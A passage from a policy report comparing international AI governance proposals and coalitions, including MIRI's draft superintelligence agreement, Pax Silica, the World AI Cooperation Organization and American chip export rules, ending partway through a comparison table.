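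Amendments would take effect once every member of the Executive Council agreed. Other parties could make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote. The United States and China could therefore change every party's duties, and either could prevent a third country from joining the council.

The exit clause uses the NPT's "supreme interests" language but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to help the others confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI. It would also have to transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a site the council approved, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face sanctions or military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

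These exit terms directly address the problem North Korea exposed, because a state could not keep what it had built up as a member after withdrawing. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with exit terms that go so far. It is doubtful that a host state would obey them. A government that believed its supreme interests were in danger would have to give up some of its most valuable technology while its main rival watched. If it refused, the other members could enforce the clause only by threatening a nuclear power.

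Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prevent states from leaving. They mention stronger methods that they left out of the agreement's text, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. These methods would work even if the departing government did not cooperate, but they would make states much more afraid to join.

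A member may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the council must approve it unanimously. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own soil. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's own intelligence services, permanent inspectors at declared sites and whistleblowers. These may be enough to find a very large data centre, but they admit that groups of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to locate.

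### Two earlier drafts with wider control

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, with regulation starting at 10<sup>21</sup>. The treaty would be open to all states. Its parties would review the limits at least once a year and negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could adjust them. The articles on these duties give the United States and China no special role, so the draft does little to explain why either would accept a limit that other countries could help change.

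MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same upper limit, and its *Article I* also denies AI infrastructure to outsiders. However, it would create a much stronger international agency. Under *Article III*, a conference with one vote for each state would elect ten members of a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other five seats, without a veto.

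| Subject | Earlier treaty draft | Later agreement by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese votes on the council | 2 of 15 | 2 of 2 at the start |
| Changing the training limits | Majority of the council | Either country can veto |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both countries must agree |
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
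| Amending the treaty | Any party can block | Only council members can block |

The two versions distribute power very differently. In the earlier one, ten council members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could change the training limit against the wishes of both host states. A majority could also send inspectors to either host state. Small states would have much more protection, since no amendment could pass if they objected.

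The exit terms are nearly the same. Article XV of the earlier draft also requires 12 months' notice, certification and the surrender of chips, but it puts the international agency in charge of the process. In the later agreement, the council members share that role, so the United States would have to satisfy China if it withdrew.

A host state would find the later version easier to accept because nobody could outvote it. However, that version provides weaker inspection of the two countries where a violation would matter most.

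### Objections to the MIRI agreement

A government might see the agreement as an unacceptable loss of sovereignty, because foreign inspectors would work permanently inside its data centres and a rival could forbid its companies to train a model. Scher and colleagues reply that their design keeps this loss as small as possible, because the two powers would verify compliance through their own agencies rather than through a world body. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and military sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. They concede that such exceptions could make the agreement look unfair.

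They also answer the fear that the tracking of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They argue that an aligned superintelligence might give perhaps one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in existence, which would endanger freedom more than inspections would. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement.

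Other countries' main objection is that the United States and China would rule over everyone else. For example, if the Netherlands joined, ASML would need both countries' approval to sell a machine for making AI chips to a factory in another member country, and the Dutch government would have no vote on the council. Yet the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be essential.

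Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects where power lies and that a small council can respond faster. Speed matters because the limits might need frequent changes. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could achieve what had needed about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> at the start. They leave room for more council members and expect states with leverage over AI to negotiate for seats. However, MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the agreement says that the council might "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the United States and China.

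The two-state council also differs from the precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for it, the NPT's board of governors, by which they mean the IAEA Board. The IAEA Board has 35 members, gives advanced states secure seats, and decides by majority. A similar board for AI could guarantee seats for the host states and the chip suppliers, but the United States and China would have to accept that others could outvote them.

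The last objection is that neither host state would sign. Scher and colleagues agree that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to do so. MIRI answers that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, and that a serious accident or public pressure could produce it. This is possible, but alarmed leaders might still prefer a national project or a weaker treaty to this agreement.

Their more practical answer is to proceed in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited information sharing. They would then set up secure communications and warn each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The incident channel the two governments have already agreed on would be an early form of those secure communications.

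## The American and Chinese coalitions: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The MIRI draft would put the United States and China at the head of a single agreement. Each has instead founded its own group without the other. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Twenty-nine states, including China, signed the founding treaty of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026.

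A host state that founds a group doesn't need to be persuaded to join it. It writes the terms, and other governments have to decide whether the joining condition, R + A + P ≥ C, holds for them. The founder can offer benefits to members (A), threaten outsiders with penalties (P) and keep its own costs close to zero by leaving its developers out of the agreement.

### What the Pax Silica Declaration promises and asks

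The *Pax Silica Declaration* runs to roughly 500 words, and many of its sentences open with phrases such as "We recognize" or "We believe". It offers members three main things:

- partnership in every part of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models";
- shared work on infrastructure, incentives and private investment;
- access for "trusted partners" to the full range of technology behind the AI economy, which the signatories "will endeavor to provide".

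In return, members should reduce "excessive dependencies" and buy from reliable partners. They should also screen investments for security risks, respond to dumping and overcapacity, and help one another enforce their policies on sensitive technology and critical infrastructure.

The Pax Silica declaration is voluntary. It has no deadlines, votes, secretariat or procedure for expelling a member, and it leaves members to enforce their "respective" policies. If a Chinese company tried to buy a maker of chip equipment in Japan, the declaration would encourage Japan to examine the sale closely, but Japan could block it only under its own law.

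The declaration places no limits on what AI systems can do and has no provisions on testing models, reporting incidents or restricting training. It mentions frontier models only as an area for partnership.

The text does not name China, although China dominates the supply of several critical minerals and is the obvious source of the dependencies in question. VOA reported that the State Department said at the launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country.

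The wording may also have changed slightly. The December 2025 version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy". A copy on the Lithuanian government's website leaves out that paragraph, which would make the text easier for other governments to sign.

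### From seven signatories to 25

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* lists seven countries that signed at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. VOA names six, omitting Britain. By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories, counting the EU as one.

Much of this growth came in one week in June 2026, when ten countries joined around the time of a summit in Washington, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). India was not in the original group, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it as a member by then, along with the Netherlands, Germany, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan.

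The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists the reasons as more resilient supply chains, new opportunities for European business and a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had just proposed a second Chips Act to strengthen the EU's own semiconductor supply chains, so it presented cooperation with the United States as adding to European capacity rather than replacing it.

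Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan as participants, though Taiwan is not one of the 25 signatories. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all take part, so the coalition includes the main chip suppliers that the September call for control of frontier models largely lacked.

Bean also lists the usual criticisms that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that its membership is inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are missing. He still considers it the best-placed plurilateral initiative of its kind.

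### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. According to MLex, its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. ITIF says the statement also aims to widen access to AI, increase its development and use, and strengthen digital infrastructure.

This is almost the opposite of the demands in the September call. A government that followed the statement closely would be less likely to require developers to have their models tested before release. The United States would not have to change its policy to follow the text, since the administration's policy already matches it.

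The statement does not appear to have restrained its signatories much. Kazakhstan signed it in June, although it already had an AI law, and in September its president endorsed the call for mandatory testing. Seven other members of Pax Silica also endorsed the call: Australia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. So did the president of the European Commission. These governments evidently thought they could join an American supply-chain coalition and still ask for rules that the American government opposes.

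### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, ten members of Pax Silica signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration in full.

It mainly adds two definitions. "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or acquisition by hostile actors would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage". Technologies also count if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the participants' economic or national security. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, transport, communications,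 energy and the digital platforms that connect them, if disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm.

The signatories call the protection of both "a shared endeavor". Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, explained to the *Financial Times* that the technology to design a chip, the machines to make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. Guancha's Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) relays his remarks.

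The definitions would probably cover the weights of a leading model, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Members would then have a common interest in stopping a rival from stealing them. The reference to "misuse" is the closest the text comes to addressing dangerous capabilities, and it too is about keeping the technology from those who should not have it. Under the text, a developer that guarded its weights well could train as powerful a model as it liked.

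The State Department proposed five working groups to put the declaration into practice:

1. policy frameworks that favour innovation;
2. the use of AI in key sectors;
3. cooperation across the supply chain;
4. "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security;
5. the security and resilience of AI.

The fifth could in time discuss how to test models, but nothing in the declaration requires it to.

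According to a footnote, "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence for some participants. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the American term comes from an executive order by Trump. Without the footnote, other governments might have seemed to be signing a text about machines that surpass human abilities.

Guancha points out that the declaration creates no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding limits on exports to China. It also reports that some EU governments find Washington's proposed rules too broad and fear for Europe's freedom to regulate. Helberg nevertheless expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, according to Anews, but there is no confirmation that they did.

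The three American-led texts compare as follows:

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Trusted suppliers and shared projects |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Growth over strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | What to protect, and working groups |

The least demanding text has the most signatories, which fits the trade-off between depth and breadth. However, the comparison puts the San Francisco Declaration at a slight disadvantage, because it is the newest text and the ten governments signed it at a meeting for the coalition's founders.

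### How WAICO became a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Xi took the idea to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that November. Russian President Vladimir Putin backed it in February 2026. In June, Chinese officials said they were stepping up preparations and welcomed all parties, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

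Kazinform's *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that Kazakhstan's AI ministry invited public comments on joining the World AI Cooperation Organization until 15 July 2026. Its minister signed the treaty the next day. The ministry had said that up to 50 states were taking part at that stage, so many of them may have held back from signing.

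The 29 original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Venezuela. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU member was among them. At the end of July, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight brought the total to 37, and one more state made it 38.

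Georgia had also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024. Its two signatures show that a state can support both a development organisation led by China and a human-rights treaty written largely by Western governments, as long as neither group objects.

### What the treaty is known to contain

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is not part of the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

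RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of communications authorities in and around the former Soviet Union, describes more practical functions. WAICO would harmonise technical standards, make members' systems work together and support open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Kazakhstan's ministry adds that the shared approaches to governance and safety would apply only to civilian AI.

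The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. The founders have not explained in their public announcements how members vote, who pays for the organisation, what conditions a new member must meet or how many ratifications the treaty needs. If each of the 38 members had one vote and a majority could adopt rules, 20 small states could outvote China. If China could veto decisions or paid for most of the budget, the organisation would be much closer to an instrument of Chinese policy.

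China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the one-sentence decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China had been the first country to ratify and work to establish the organisation was still under way, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia then accepted the agreement, which has the same legal effect as ratifying it. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that the prime minister had signed the decree and that Russia's foreign ministry would notify China, which keeps the treaty's official records.

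It is uncertain whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru states that it took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree. The date more likely belongs only to the decree, because the treaty could have taken effect that day only if it needed very few ratifications or if several more states ratified it within days of Russia.

The members have started to meet anyway. At their first meeting, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian diplomat also urged governments to counter military uses of AI, which fall outside the civilian remit that Kazakhstan's ministry described.

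China's ratification matters because it is rare for a state to consent to be bound by an AI treaty. The United States has signed one but not ratified it. However, a founding treaty mainly creates an organisation and its procedures, and none of the announced aims would require a Chinese developer to test a model or delay its release.

### The case for each coalition

Helberg set out the American case in a speech at the Hudson Institute. He said the United States had to win a race on three fronts: the quality of its technology, its share of the world market and the security of its supply chains. On market share, he aimed to make American-led systems "the global default". He argued that opponents were using supply chains as tools of coercion.

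China used its near-monopoly over some critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war that Trump began in 2025. The strongest argument for Pax Silica is probably that members that rely on Chinese minerals would be safer with a second supplier. This would be true even for members that have no interest in an AI race or do not think one country must win it.

Xi told the Shanghai conference that WAICO would help build a more equitable system of governance, according to a summary by Caixin Global. He also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI with six regional or international blocs, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Guterres praised China's open-source models at the same event and said that poorer countries needed affordable computing power.

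These offers are useful, but Xi did not reserve them for WAICO's members. One of the six blocs is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which includes Singapore and the Philippines, both members of Pax Silica. A government could therefore receive much of the help without joining, so the offers add little to A. They may still earn goodwill for China and introduce more countries to its technology.

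Russia's government had commercial reasons as well. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models and that membership would help it sell its technology abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. He also wanted transparent rules for technologies that operate across borders.

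### What each side says about the other

After the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups and ideological divisions, VOA reported. Xi had already warned in July against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times interpreted as a rebuke of American policy. The complaint has some basis, since the declaration's phrase "undue economic leverage", read broadly, could make almost any important export a national security matter.

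China is less open than this criticism implies. According to Reuters, Beijing is considering limiting foreign access to some of China's leading models. Such limits would weaken one of WAICO's main attractions, because members would then depend on Chinese permission much as Pax Silica's members depend on American permission.

An American official told Reuters that China had designed WAICO to promote a competing vision of AI. That description is reasonable, but China could just as reasonably say the same of the United States and Pax Silica.

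WAICO's lack of rich members is a better reason to doubt its influence, but The Business Times argues that it can shape the use of AI without formal authority. One way to do so is through standards. If 38 governments adopted a common format for health data that Chinese systems already used, Chinese suppliers could sell to all of them at once. American companies would first have to adapt their products, even though no member had voted to exclude them.

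### The demand to choose

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the American government was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not belong to both coalitions (carried by AsiaOne as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The report relies on an American official and a draft State Department letter addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement.

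The letter treats signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China. The official was more direct, telling Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

The draft letter had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department would not comment. The exclusivity condition is therefore a reported plan, and there is no evidence that the United States has enforced it. Kazakhstan was still listed as a Pax Silica member in November.

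The condition would also be new. The Pax Silica Declaration does not forbid members from joining another organisation, and it was written before the treaty existed. Because the declaration is non-binding, though, the United States would not need a legal basis to remove a member. It could stop inviting that member's government to meetings and leave that country's companies out of joint projects.

The American concern has some basis, because a state in both groups might learn about weak points in the coalition's supply chains or help restricted technology reach China. But the United States could reduce that danger more directly by requiring security rules for particular projects. A ban on joining both groups would also punish a government that joined WAICO only for training places and weather forecasts.

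### When the threat would work

An illustrative calculation shows which states would give way. Suppose a government values membership of the American coalition at a and of the Chinese one at b. If it keeps both, the United States will expel it with probability q.

- Keeping both is worth b + (1 − q)a on average.
- Leaving the Chinese group is worth a.

The government should leave the Chinese group if q > b/a. With a = 5 and b = 3, it would leave only if it thought the chance of expulsion was above 60 percent. If the American coalition were worth only 2 to it, it would stay in the Chinese group even if expulsion were certain. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out other penalties, such as tighter limits on chip sales.

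The threat would change nothing for Japan or Australia, which have shown no interest in WAICO. It would also be weak against the at least ten states that have signed the AI Opportunity Statement without joining Pax Silica, a commitment Reuters describes as symbolic. Pax Silica members have more to lose because they have access to shared investment in AI projects.

Expelling a member would also hurt the United States. American officials celebrated Kazakhstan in June as the coalition's first Central Asian member because it has large reserves of critical minerals. Expelling Kazakhstan to deprive China of resources might leave China as Kazakhstan's main alternative partner. Unlike the tariffs in Nordhaus's model, expulsion would bring the United States no revenue.

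### States in both camps

Kazakhstan is the only country that Reuters could identify in both groups. One of its ministers, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington in June, according to Kazpravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026), and the WAICO treaty in Shanghai about three weeks later.

Qatar may also belong to both coalitions. It is a member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, while *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*, an article on the Kazakh technology site Profit.kz, lists it among WAICO's 29 founders. The Reuters report, published a month later, conflicts with that list, and the discrepancy remains unresolved. If Profit.kz is right, the United States accepted a WAICO signatory into its inner group three months after drafting the letter.

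Madiyev explained Kazakhstan's position by saying that states were competing for technology, talent, computing power and data, and for a part in shaping international rules. Kazakhstan is planning a complex of data centres with up to one gigawatt of power, which would need a very large number of AI chips, probably of American design. China is a neighbour and a possible source of open models. Choosing one coalition over the other would therefore leave Kazakhstan with fewer suppliers for one of its largest projects.

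President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that AI offered a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition, according to Caixin Global. He offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, similarly called for AI to connect countries instead of dividing them geopolitically, and asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power.

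States that belong to both coalitions could help with a wider agreement, because they would know what each group was planning and could propose the same technical standard or incident report in both. The exclusivity condition would rule out dual membership. The loss might be small, however, because the United States and China already discuss AI risks directly and do not need an intermediary such as Kazakhstan.

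### What the founders have accepted for their own developers

Pax Silica and WAICO have very different legal forms, but they are similar in how little they ask of the companies that build the leading models:

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Non-binding declarations | Founding treaty |
| Signatories | 25 by August 2026 | 38 |
| Benefits for members | Investment projects and, where possible, technology | Shared standards and support for open-source AI |
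| Other host state | Outside | Outside |
| Founder's duties over its own developers | None | None announced |

Neither the United States nor China has promised its coalition that it will limit model training, submit models to outside testing or let other members inspect data centres. Xi said in Shanghai that China would improve its laws and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe and controllable, but that was a statement of national policy, which China can change without consulting WAICO. The United States, by contrast, asked its partners to endorse light regulation.

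Pax Silica exists to secure supplies and WAICO to spread access, so it would be odd to judge them as failed safety treaties. Both might do their jobs well, but their membership lists can still give a false impression of progress in governing AI, since a host state can lead a coalition of dozens of countries without accepting any new limit on its own companies.

The members have not used the bargaining power they have. Japan and South Korea, two of the main chip suppliers, both signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States promises nothing in return about what American companies may build.

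## Access to AI chips as the reward for accepting rules

An AI agreement could use the chip suppliers' bargaining power to attract members by reserving advanced chips for states that accept its rules. This would raise A, the value of members' benefits, in the joining condition R + A + P ≥ C.

The exchange has four steps:

1. A state adopts agreed rules, for example that developers must test large models before release and that data centres must protect them from theft.
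2. An inspector checks that the state enforces these rules.
3. Exporting governments license the sale of advanced chips to companies in that state.
4. The inspector keeps checking, and the exporters stop licensing new chips if the state no longer complies.

A state without a leading developer gives up little by regulating the largest training runs, because no company there carries them out. Suppose its cost of joining, C, is 4 and it values the reduction in risk, R, at 1. Without any penalties, it would join if access to chips was worth at least 3 to it.

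### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Like the IAEA in the nuclear field, the agency would develop standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI.

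The agency would examine companies and their data centres. It could begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with what they actually do, then add remote checks that show how companies use their chips without revealing the content of the work. Visits to the largest data centres would come last. Belfield expects this to take time, since the IAEA did not agree its model rules for inspections until 13 years after its founding.

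The proposal doesn't specify who would formally decide whether a state had complied. The agency would supply evidence, but the exporting governments would issue the licences and could restore access later. An exporter could therefore favour its allies, accepting weak rules from them while rejecting similar ones from a country it distrusted.

A state that lost access to new chips could keep its existing ones. Belfield argues that losing access would still put the state at a disadvantage, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. If the state's best system matched the world's leading one when exports stopped, and the computing power of leading systems kept doubling every nine months, the state's system would have a sixteenth of the leading system's computing power after three years.

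A country denied chips could still improve its models. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, after three years the same hardware could produce a model that had once needed 27 times as much computing. Denying chips would therefore damage a country's competitiveness more reliably than it would prevent dangerous models.

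Exporters would first need to know where the chips were. Belfield suggests a registry that could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check a random sample of chips and sellers. Later chips could have features that confirm their location, for example by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a coded signal. The controls would cover only about one in 400,000 chips produced, so they would not affect ordinary electronics.

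Belfield thinks the agreement would need only five chip-producing places to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects the agency to begin without China because of the countries' rivalry, fears of espionage and Chinese anger over export controls. But the agreement could let China earn access to chips through verified safeguards.

### Chips for Peace

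O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggested a similar bargain and named it after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes.
- Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- They would work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

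A central organisation would publish standards, but each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would add their own intelligence and diplomatic pressure.

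| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | An international AI agency | A central organisation, other members and powerful states' own agencies |
| Who decides on access | Exporting members, using the agency's evidence | Members, by expelling a state, although the procedure remains open |
| Cost of refusing the rules | No large purchases of new advanced chips | Loss of advanced chips and AI software |
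| Duties of an exporting host state | Regulate its frontier developers | Regulate its frontier developers and share benefits |

O'Keefe warns that a state might accept shared chips or models and then leave the agreement but keep them. This is a reason to offer some benefits as a continuing service. If a member received computing time in another member's data centre, the provider could cut off access the day the member broke the rules, whereas chips installed in the member's own building would keep working.

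The plan also depends on governments regulating their own companies in good faith. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments may be lenient with national champions, or develop advanced systems themselves and exempt those systems from the rules.

### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The United States came closest to a worldwide system of conditional access in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, set out the plan on 13 January in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

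The Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three groups:

| Destination | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners | No licence necessary |
| Most other countries | Officials would normally approve licences until the country reached its allocation, then refuse them |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Officials would normally refuse licences |

Small orders did not count towards a country's allocation. Large data-centre companies could apply for a general authorisation to build around the world. They would have to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and its close partners, and no more than 7 percent in any other country. American companies would also have to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore place up to 250,000 outside the United States and its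 close partners, but would have to use at least four countries to place that many.

A government in the middle group could double its allocation, from the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips to 100,000, by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The bureau promised access to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations", but the conditions mainly covered model theft and chip diversion, and did not require a government to have models tested for dangerous abilities.

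The rule divided American allies. Hudson Institute commentary reports concern in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, three NATO members left out of the top group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured keeping tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better. It also recommended using chips to bargain with countries not firmly aligned with either the United States or China.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but the bureau never enforced it. Because nobody had to comply, we can't tell from the rule's history whether country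 allocations would have changed other governments' behaviour. The withdrawal does show that a new president can remove the reward within months.

### Deals with governments and the American export programme

The Trump administration has since negotiated more directly with buyers. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to bring its national security rules, including its safeguards against diversion, closer to American ones. That November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

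The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) supported such partnerships in the Gulf as long as safeguards prevented the two countries from overtaking the United States in AI computing. That condition would protect the exporter's lead, whether or not the models in those data centres were safe.

The American AI export programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes sales abroad. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, and the US government can help with loans and diplomatic support. A foreign government qualifies chiefly by being willing to buy American technology. The programme could compete with a safety agreement, since a country that can simply buy chips has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for them.

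### The rule of 15 November 2026

American controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, wherever those companies operated, but they could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new limits on this practice on 15 November. The limits took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

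The US rules on remote access to AI chips apply to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

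For example, a Norwegian data centre could rent 500 H100 chips to Chinese companies without this licence, but would need one to rent them 1,000. Two linked data centres renting out 500 each would also exceed the limit. At the speeds in the earlier example of 16 H100 chips, 750 chips would take about 16 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations and more than four years to reach California's frontier threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

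Suppliers must check who owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the operator will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

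The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports the sales. Such licences were already required for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They are now also required for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

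Membership of Pax Silica did not exempt Singapore and the Emirates from the rule, which the bureau announced on the day they signed the San Francisco Declaration. The bureau also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status under American export controls, which gives states a direct incentive to change their rules. The Vanguard USA reported that, in the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Pressure over chips may have contributed to that decision, although the report does not establish the reason.

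### What the American conditions protect

| Policy | Main condition | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule (2025, withdrawn) | Security measures and limits on quantity | Preventing diversion and keeping the American lead |
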